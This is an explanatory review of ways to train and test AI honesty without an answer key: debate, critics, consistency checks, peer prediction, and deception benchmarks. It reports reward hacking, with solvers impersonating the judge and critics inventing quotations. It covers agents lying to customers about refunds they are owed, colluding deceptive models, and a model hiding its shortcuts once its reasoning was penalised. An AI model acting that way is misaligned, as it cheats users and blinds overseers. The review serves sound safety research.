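Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

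#### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when an opponent helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, the solver defended its answer unopposed. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

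| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critic, summarising the critic's objection instead. Both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are few to base a rule on.

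One critique produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A developer could save money by having the critic speak only once. But the models were ready-made, and a critic may behave differently when training rewards it for winning.

#### Training the debaters

Early results from training debaters were encouraging but modest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating several arguments and keeping the most successful. In that experiment, adding a critic improved the solver's accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

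Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran full reinforcement learning on a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model learned to act as both a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacked the answer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If it judged the answer correct six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to evaluate the results.

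Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten answers contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, these tricks did not become widespread, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so stable accuracy matters more than a higher peak.

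The solver's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. Adding the critic therefore achieved 2.1 of the 4.7 points gained with the answer key, or about 45%.

The result depended on limiting the critic's length. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solver's answer and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy in this setting, which it did not do when Elasky and colleagues used untrained models.

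Instructions to be honest made little difference. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward when the solver won, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Similarly, a solver told to give wrong answers soon learned to give right ones because they were easier to defend.

Kenton and colleagues consider transfer to tasks without an answer key the most important open question. In mathematics, a critic can point to definite errors. But if a critic of the museum's biography called the pumping station ugly, the judge would have nothing to check, and the better speaker would probably win.

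### A critic that names one claim to check

Debate leaves the final decision to a judge that the critic may fool. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside check instead. The critic reads a draft and names the one claim most likely to be false. For biographies, FActScore checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed.

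Let R(c) be 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. Every claim in a draft is true exactly when the smallest R(c) is 1, so the method only needs to check a claim with the lowest R(c), provided that the critic can find one. If three of a draft's 27 claims are false, checking a random claim would pass the draft 89% of the time, while a perfect critic would always pick a false one.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who did not appear in training. The last column counts the checks made during training.

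| Training | True claims | False claims | Precision | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The last two methods have similar precision and the test included only 50 people, so the reduction in checks is the more reliable result. The writer also avoided the common problem of saying less, perhaps because Wu and colleagues fixed the number of sentences.

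The critic has to keep learning. With a four-billion-parameter model, a fixed critic gave about the same precision as one trained alongside the writer (82.5% against 81.7%), but the writer made only 17.8 true claims per biography with the fixed critic, compared with 21.6 with the trained one. In programming, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42% to 34% as the writer adapted, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The outside check matters even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

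Omissions remain a problem, as they do when every claim is checked. The critic in the biography experiments could name only claims the text makes, so it could not flag the museum's draft for never mentioning Pell. The method allows broader criteria, such as "tells the reader who designed the valve", but the outside check would then require reading the letter and judging what a reader of the draft would conclude.

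## Agreement between answers and peer prediction as substitutes for an answer key

RLAC still needs Wikipedia to check the claim its critic selects. When no source covers a person, a developer can at least check whether the model's answers about that person agree. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that compared two answers to a short question. Other methods compare ten or twenty answers, and some do this for each claim in a biography.

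### Comparing a text with the model's other attempts

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from how a model chooses its next word. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" is much more probable than any other profession. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so repeated attempts will name different ones. Their method has the model write the same text N more times, and a language model then judges whether each new version supports each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is

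(number of versions that do not support it) / N

A higher score means the sentence is more likely to be invented. Suppose the museum asks for ten more drafts of the Garside biography. In five he resigns after a quarrel with the chairman, in three because of ill health, and in two after a dispute over his pension. The sentence about the quarrel scores 0.5, and the sentence about his joining date scores 0 because every draft copies the date from the staff list.

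Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, using 20 extra versions of each. People had found errors in 73% of the sentences. A biography's average score correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of its accuracy. A variant that needs much less computation, based on the word in each sentence that is rarest across the versions, reached 0.65. When the researchers replaced the 20 versions with outside evidence (the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article), the correlation rose to 0.86.

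### Measuring the spread of meanings

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. In Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
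3. A formula measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups.

If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is

SE = −Σ p ln p

For the ten accounts of Garside's resignation, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten accounts gave the same reason and 2.30 if each gave a different one. This version only counts answers, so it works without access to the model's probabilities.

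Grouping by meaning matters because "he fell out with the chairman" and "he quarrelled with the chairman" make the same claim in different words. But the grouping can be too strict. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as made up.

Biographies need an extra step because one draft may cover Garside's family and another his career. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to every question. They then average the entropy across each claim's questions.

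AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, while an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer had 0.69. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, semantic entropy also did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

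More recent tests found much weaker detection. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 17 datasets and four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models. The last column shows a simpler measure, based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its single original answer.

| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Word probabilities |
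|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Writing from retrieved documents | 0.51–0.61 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Summaries | 0.52–0.56 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.54–0.64 |

The word probabilities beat semantic entropy for every model on all three tasks, and they don't require sampling repeated answers. Li and colleagues drew only five samples per question, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues, and included multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of the drop. But *BEACON* (2026) reports similar figures on another benchmark, 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for checks in the style of SelfCheckGPT. Either method could help the museum decide which claims to look up first, but neither is accurate enough to replace looking them up.

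### Inventions that never vary

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not cover mistakes a model learned from its training data or lies it tells in pursuit of a reward. A model can repeat either in every sample.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on repeated mistakes. They called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer was wrong and all 15 further samples had the same meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 when the wrong answers were unstable, but only 0.36–0.54 when they were self-consistent. Scores can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no spread while some correct answers vary a little, so the detector ranks the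 wrong answers as more trustworthy.

Larger models don't solve this problem. Across nine models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, unstable errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. The judges on Zhou's panel often accepted the same wrong answers, but they could see those answers, and a model may accept a plausible mistake that it would not have made itself.

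Training can also make a model consistently repeat an invention that used to appear in only some of its drafts. If a reward model gives higher scores to drafts that mention the quarrel, GRPO makes the quarrel more common. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.33 when nine drafts in ten mention it, and to 0 when all ten do. The museum has no new information about Garside's resignation, but the entropy no longer warns that the quarrel may be invented.

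Long texts can have a similar effect within a single draft. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, divided the unsupported claims of four small models into those that began a run of inventions and those that directly followed another invention. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. Once a model has written that Garside quarrelled with the chairman, it can naturally continue by writing that the two men never spoke again. It may therefore produce the second claim quite consistently, although that claim has no more basis than the first.

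In the same experiments, a model with eight billion parameters made fewer unsupported claims overall than the smallest model, but they were more clustered. In the larger model, an unsupported claim was 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.08 times in the smallest model.

### Using agreement to choose training examples

An exact vote needs identical answers, which two translations of a paragraph almost never are. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, replace exact matches with similarity. A small model converts each answer into a list of numbers, a vector, that represents its meaning. An answer's score is its average similarity to the other answers:

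score(a) = (1/n) Σ cos(a, b)

Here n is the number of answers, the sum runs over every other answer b, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each prompt the model writes 64 answers, and a clustering program discards those far from the main group. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring remaining answer to the lowest-scoring one.

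The researchers tried this on translation and summarisation with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it improved nearly every result. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model's score for translating German rose from 16.4 to 20.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Two alternatives, having the model grade its own answers and rewarding its confidence, sometimes did better but sometimes ruined the model. Rewarding confidence reduced one 8-billion-parameter model's German score from 20.2 to 0.

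As a check, they also trained models to prefer the answer with the lowest similarity score. These models nearly always did worse than before training, so the scores carried some information about quality.

This method suits translation because good translations of the same source text share its meaning. Nothing in the folder would lead good drafts to agree on why Garside resigned, so voting would favour whichever reason the drafts gave most often. It would also count against a lone draft that credited Agnes Pell. Using agreement as a continuing reward also risks the collapse seen in self-play.

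### Paying an answer for predicting other answers

Peer prediction rewards people for giving answers that help predict what others say, rather than for simply agreeing with them. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to collect honest feedback that nobody can check, such as product ratings. Their scheme uses one person's rating to predict another's and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction is.

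A related method is Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004). It asks people for their own answer and for a guess at how common each answer will be. Apart from a payment for good guesses, an answer earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average of the guesses. Suppose 30% of a group of historians say that Pell designed the valve, when the group had predicted 20%. That answer earns ln 1.5, or 0.41. If 70% say Garside when the group had predicted 80%, that answer earns −0.13. The minority can win because historians who have read the letter also know that most of their colleagues haven't. If nobody has read it, the method can't help.

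Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, unlike in debate. One participant's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, predicts the target twice, once with the source in view and once without it. The source earns

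log P(target | source) − log P(target)

The source's score is positive if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Each participant serves as the source for each of the others, and the scores are added up.

For example, suppose two models read letters from inventors and answer yes or no to whether the writer credits someone else. Each model answers yes half the time, and the two agree 80% of the time. An expert given these rates assigns the target's answer a probability of 0.5 before seeing the source's answer. After seeing it, the expert assigns 0.8 to the same answer and 0.2 to the opposite one. The source's reward is ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 nats if the answers match and ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 nats if they differ.

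| Behaviour | Answers match | Source's average score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are honest | 80% | 0.19 |
| Source always answers "yes", and the expert expects this | 50% | 0 |
| Source always answers "yes", but the expert believes it | 50% | −0.22 |
| Source alone inverts its answers | 20% | −0.64 |
| Both models invert their answers | 80% | 0.19 |
| Source is honest while the target inverts | 20% | −0.64 |

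A constant answer earns nothing because it gives the expert no information. A model that lies while the other is honest loses heavily, provided the expert expects honesty. But if both models lie in the same way, their answers match as often as honest models' answers would, and they earn exactly what honest models earn. If one of them then becomes honest, it loses as much as a lone liar among honest models.

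### The theorem and its assumptions

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no participant can raise its average score by lying while the others remain honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The result extends a three-agent result by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu.

The first part of the proof subtracts the average score of a participant that alters its answers from that of an honest one. The difference is a KL divergence, the same measure of distance that limits drift in RLHF, and is never negative. The second part shows that the average honest score is the mutual information between two participants' answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer can reduce this information but not increase it. Swapping every "yes" for "no" leaves it unchanged, so joint inversion ties with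 honesty. Honesty therefore has the highest payoff of any equilibrium, but other equilibria may match it.

In the theorem, honesty means reporting one's own private answer, whether or not it is true. Two participants who share a misconception can earn a good score by sincerely reporting it.

The theorem also assumes that all participants and experts share one prior, a common view of how likely each combination of private answers is. Models with different training data will not share one exactly. A second theorem therefore draws the priors at random from one population and shows that honesty is still nearly optimal, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

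(16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here, I is the upper limit on how much one answer can reveal about another, L is the upper limit on how far the priors disagree, ε is the most anyone could gain by lying, and |A| is the number of possible answers.

This bound is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but not for prose. If I + L is 1, ε is 0.1 nats and δ is 0.05, a question with four possible answers needs about 720 participants and 720 experts. If any text of up to 1,023 characters is a possible answer, it needs about 800,000 of each. The bound is a sufficient condition, so a much smaller number may be enough in practice. But it gives no guarantee for free text with a handful of models, so the evidence for that case has to come from experiments.

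### Experiments with very small experts

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B dishonest by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to reverse this with peer prediction, using 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law. They used the known answers to these questions only to measure the results.

The participants were four copies of the eight-billion-parameter model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about 60 times smaller. Its input contained three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the target's actual words. They then used DPO to train the dishonest model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers.

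This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades from an ordinary judge recovered less, even when the judge had seven billion parameters. The result is striking for such a small expert, but three of the four participants were honest, and every question had a definite answer they could converge on.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish an honest copy of a model from a copy instructed to write false but convincing answers. Detection generally improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

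They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most answers alone, so a witness adds little. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so their predictions get much better if the testimony is honest and much worse if it is false.

The pattern is not uniform. In a comparison of individual pairs, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions. But a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 81% of questions with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, and a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% with 7-billion-parameter participants. A developer would need to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting one, as Qiu and colleagues also recommend.

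### Shared mistakes, copies and long texts

A high peer prediction score is weaker evidence of correctness than of honesty. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are always low when one of the two variables is binary, as correctness is here.

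They also compared average scores with average accuracy by subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that higher scores went with lower accuracy. Biographies are mostly general knowledge. As in self-play, separate attempts at an obscure fact may agree on the most plausible guess.

A weak expert could make this worse. Suppose most copies of a model invent the quarrel with the chairman, and a small expert has never seen the story. The expert might give the quarrel a probability of 0.05 before reading the source and 0.9 after reading a source that mentions it. The invention would then score ln 18, or 2.9 nats. A candid draft that says "the records give no reason" might lower the expert's probability to 0.02, and would lose 0.9 nats. The expert's reliance on the source helps it to penalise isolated lies, but here it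 would reward a shared invention. These numbers are hypothetical, and Qiu and colleagues did not test such a case.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction scores merely measure resemblance to an honest majority by using three honest and three deceptive models from three developers. Small experts still did well, which is good evidence against the simplest form of that objection. However, the deceptive models had no common story, and separate liars are likely to contradict each other. Near-identical models are more likely to share an invention, because copies that all find the same invention plausible would give it without coordinating.

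Deliberate collusion remains an open problem. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

There is less evidence on long texts than it first appears. Qiu and colleagues describe typical answers as 300 to 1,000 words long, but their settings cap answers at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. These answers were mostly worked solutions to questions with a single final answer. The score also covers every word of the target, so in a two-page biography, a few words about a quarrel would be a small part of what is scored. A source could earn a good score by matching the target's style.

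A developer could score claims one at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues do with semantic entropy, but none of these studies tried this with peer prediction. Neither agreement nor peer prediction would catch the sentence about the patent, because it would be the same in every draft and easy to predict from any other draft.

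## Judging deception by comparing what a model says with what it believes

Neither agreement between drafts nor a fact-check can show whether a model is lying, because the model may believe a false statement it makes. For example, a model may tell a visitor that Garside designed a valve because it never received a letter that credits Agnes Pell with the design.

To tell a lie from an honest mistake, a tester asks the model a neutral question about a fact and also pressures it to say something else. If the two answers conflict, that is evidence of a lie. The comparison needs only the model's own answers, which makes it attractive when nobody knows the correct answer.

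### Neutral questions and pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built the first large benchmark that works this way. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions approach it indirectly.
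3. A judge model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them.

The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from the belief it gave in its neutral answers. A separate accuracy score compares that belief with the correct answer. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief, so it cannot lie about the fact. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

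Ten well-known models of the time lied in 27% to 63% of examples. Across 27 models, training compute was positively correlated with the accuracy of a model's beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively correlated with its honesty (−0.60). Part of the fall in honesty may be because larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, so there are more chances to detect their lies.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that dodged every question would get full marks.

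### Agents that know what the customer is owed

MASK tests single replies, while *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tests customer-service agents over whole conversations, using a benchmark called KnownLieBench. The benchmark's 112 cases cover eight fields, including airline refunds, health insurance and debt collection. In 64 cases, a written policy based on a real law or retailer's rule supports the customer's claim. The other 48, where refusing is correct, test whether the agent and the judge can recognise that.

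Before each conversation, the agent has to pass a knowledge gate. It reads the policy, the customer's record and the request, along with a note that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. It then says whether this customer is entitled to the remedy. The researchers score a conversation for deception only if the customer is entitled to the remedy and the agent said so at the gate.

The agent then talks to a simulated customer under one of three private instructions:

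- In the honest control, it should resolve the request accurately and follow the policy.
- In the "emergent" setting, a note describes the company's financial interest and sets the agent the goal of protecting it, without mentioning lies.
- In the "instructed" setting, it must deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

Each case runs with customers who start with high, medium or low trust in the agent, giving 1,008 conversations per model. A judge, GPT-5.1, has to quote a false claim from the agent before a lie counts. The deception rate gives the eight fields equal weight:

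DR = (1/8) Σ (scored conversations with a lie / scored conversations)

The sum runs over the fields. If an agent lies in four of eight scored refund conversations and nowhere else, refunds contribute 0.5 to the sum and the deception rate is 0.5/8, or about 6%.

The table shows eight of the eighteen models. The control figures are averages over the three levels of trust, and the others are for medium trust.

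| Model | Honest control (%) | Emergent (%) | Instructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 37.5 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 | 52.2 | 85.9 |

In the emergent setting, six of the eighteen models lied in fewer than 5% of conversations at every level of trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9–16%, and the other eleven in 22–54%. The average was about 24%, compared with 69% when models were told to lie. MiniMax-M2.7 lies readily when told to but hardly ever otherwise, which shows why the researchers kept the settings separate.

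Ignorance explains little of this. In the sixteen models with published control results, the agents passed the gate in at least 89% of the cases where the customer was entitled to the remedy, and they made false claims in at most 2.1% of control conversations. But the label "emergent" fits the middle setting only loosely, because the note for refunds includes an instruction to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation", which is stronger than an incentive.

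The gate also checks only one fact. An agent can admit that a refund is due and then invent a fee. The judge counts the fee as a lie, although nobody asked the agent about fees beforehand. Among fifteen models with full records, a third of the emergent lies came from conversations in which the agent disclosed the entitlement at some point. Leaving these out lowers the average deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

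### Training on the results

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more honest, using two rewards. One depended on whether the customer received the remedy they were owed, which a program can check in the simulated company's records. The other depended on whether the judge found a lie. "Imitation" in the table means the model learned to copy its own highest-scoring conversations.

| Reward | Method | Deception rate (%) | 95% interval for the change (points) |
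|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the remedy | Imitation | 51 → 40 | −18 to −3 |
| Customer gets the remedy | DPO | 51 → 45 | −14 to +2 |
| Customer gets the remedy | GRPO | 51 → 49 | −10 to +6 |
| Judge finds no lie | Imitation | 47 → 45 | −11 to +6 |
| Judge finds no lie | DPO | 47 → 46 | −10 to +7 |

Only imitation with the remedy-based reward clearly reduced lying. That reward comes from a checker that scores whether the agent took the right action, not whether it lied. An agent that intends to pay a refund has little reason to invent a rule against it, so rewarding the right action removed some of the motive to lie. A museum has no equivalent record for checking whether a biography served its reader well.

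Imitation with the judge's verdicts had the unwelcome side effect of raising the share of lies that succeeded in the honest control from 41% to 76%, although there were few lies in that control. The share rose about as much when the researchers rewarded lies instead, so the cause was probably the conversations the model copied rather than which behavior was rewarded. The runs were short and the settings untuned, so the failure to reduce lying in four of the five rows is weak evidence that longer training would also fail.

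### What the listener comes to believe

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure the effect on the listener, so they do not need to know what the speaker believes. In one of their tasks, a model playing a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another model estimates the buyer's beliefs from the conversation. Belief misalignment is the distance that the buyer has moved from the truth, divided by the number of things the seller said:

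M = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ at the end| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ at the start|)

Here φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true of the house and 0 if not, bᵢ is the buyer's confidence, from 0 to 1, that fact i is true, and n is the number of turns the seller takes.

In an invented example, a house is cramped and has no garage, but has a garden, a new roof and a station nearby. The buyer starts with a confidence of 0.5 that the house is roomy and 0.5 that it has each of the other four features, a total distance of 2.5 from the truth. The seller says there is plenty of room for entertaining, which is false, and that parking is never a problem, which is true of the street but suggests a garage. The buyer's confidence rises to 0.9 that the house is roomy and 0.7 that it has a garage, and stays at 0.5 for the other three features. The distance is now 0.9 + 0.7 + 1.5 = 3.1, so M is (3.1 − 2.5)/2 = 0.3.

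If the seller also mentions the garden and the station, and the buyer becomes certain of both, the distance is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1, and M is (2.1 − 2.5)/4 = −0.1.

The table compares this measure with the four others that Abdulhai and colleagues tested. Each correlation is between a measure and the ratings that 20 people gave to 60 conversations. The last two columns show the results of applying each measure to the invented sale. They assume that a judge calls both misleading sentences deceptive, rates them 5 and 3 out of 5, and rates the true sentences 1.

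| Measure, averaged over the seller's turns | Correlation with people | Misleading sentences only | With two true sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception count: does a judge call the sentence deceptive? | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Deception rating: how deceptive is it, from 1 to 5? | 0.58 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Falsehood count: is it false? | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Deceptive regret: how far do the buyer's beliefs move in any direction? | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
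| Belief misalignment: how far do they move from the truth? | 0.79 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The falsehood count misses the remark about parking, and deceptive regret counts learning about the garden as harm. Belief misalignment avoids both faults and agrees best with people's judgments, but it lets true facts cancel misleading ones in the score. The buyer in the last column will still arrive at a cramped house with no garage. A seller trained on this measure could learn to offset each false impression with true details, so a developer might do better to penalise each shift in the buyer's beliefs away from the truth separately.

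Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models deceived in about 26% of turns without being instructed to. That figure equals the average deception count over their four tasks, so it appears to be based on a judge's verdicts on single sentences, not on the measure that agreed best with people's judgments.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task with PPO, with a penalty for belief misalignment over the whole conversation. The reported 77.6% reduction compares the trained model's misalignment score of 0.11 with the 0.49 scored by the ready-made assistant version of the same model. The model they started from had scored 0.42. The sales task reward was 0.40 after training, against 0.53 for the assistant version, so greater honesty may have made the model somewhat less persuasive. Imitating a filtered set of conversations gave a misalignment score of 0.25 and kept the task reward at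 0.52.

The percentage is also hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a conversation that leaves the buyer's beliefs no better or worse scores 0.5. In that case, even the assistant version left buyers slightly better informed on balance, and training made the conversations more informative.

More importantly for writing without an answer key, the experimenters had written down the true features of the house and gave them to the judge for every measure. Belief misalignment can catch true statements that mislead, but computing it still requires knowing the truth. The museum could track a simulated visitor's confidence in the false claim that Garside designed the valve alone. If the sentence about the patent raises that confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, the draft earns a penalty, even if it mentions Pell elsewhere. The museum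 can't score the account of the quarrel with the chairman this way, because nobody can supply the true facts, φ.

### Rewarding a separate confession

A model may know whether its answer is honest even when nobody else does. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. One reward model scores the answer as usual, and a separate one scores the report for honesty alone. Nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer.

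This separation matters because a single reward would punish the model for admitting a fault. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the confession to an anonymous tip line that rewards the model for turning itself in and lets it keep what it gained by misbehaving.

For one prompt in the experiments, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. It added word counts in brackets after its sentences, but some of the counts were wrong and could fool a careless judge. In its confession, the model wrote that the sentences did not have the required lengths.

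Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations it failed to confess must be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of the violations.

The training does not need labels showing whether an answer really complied. OpenAI suggests it works because giving a true account with evidence is easier for a model than inventing a consistent false one that satisfies the judge. To test this, the researchers used a weak judge for both rewards. The model learned to exploit the judge when answering, so its measured accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all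 its violations.

That is encouraging for tasks without ground truth, but the experiment was small, and honesty may stop being the easiest strategy if training on confessions continues longer. Most missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. A confession could reveal that the model left Pell out on purpose or had no source for the quarrel, but if the model believed the quarrel was real, it would have nothing to confess. A confession also doesn't change the answer's reward, so training would keep rewarding drafts that include the quarrel unless a developer acted on the confessions.

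### Penalising what a model admits in its reasoning

Many models also disclose misbehaviour in the reasoning they write before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this reasoning in a small run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report.

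Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common during the run, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more common. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

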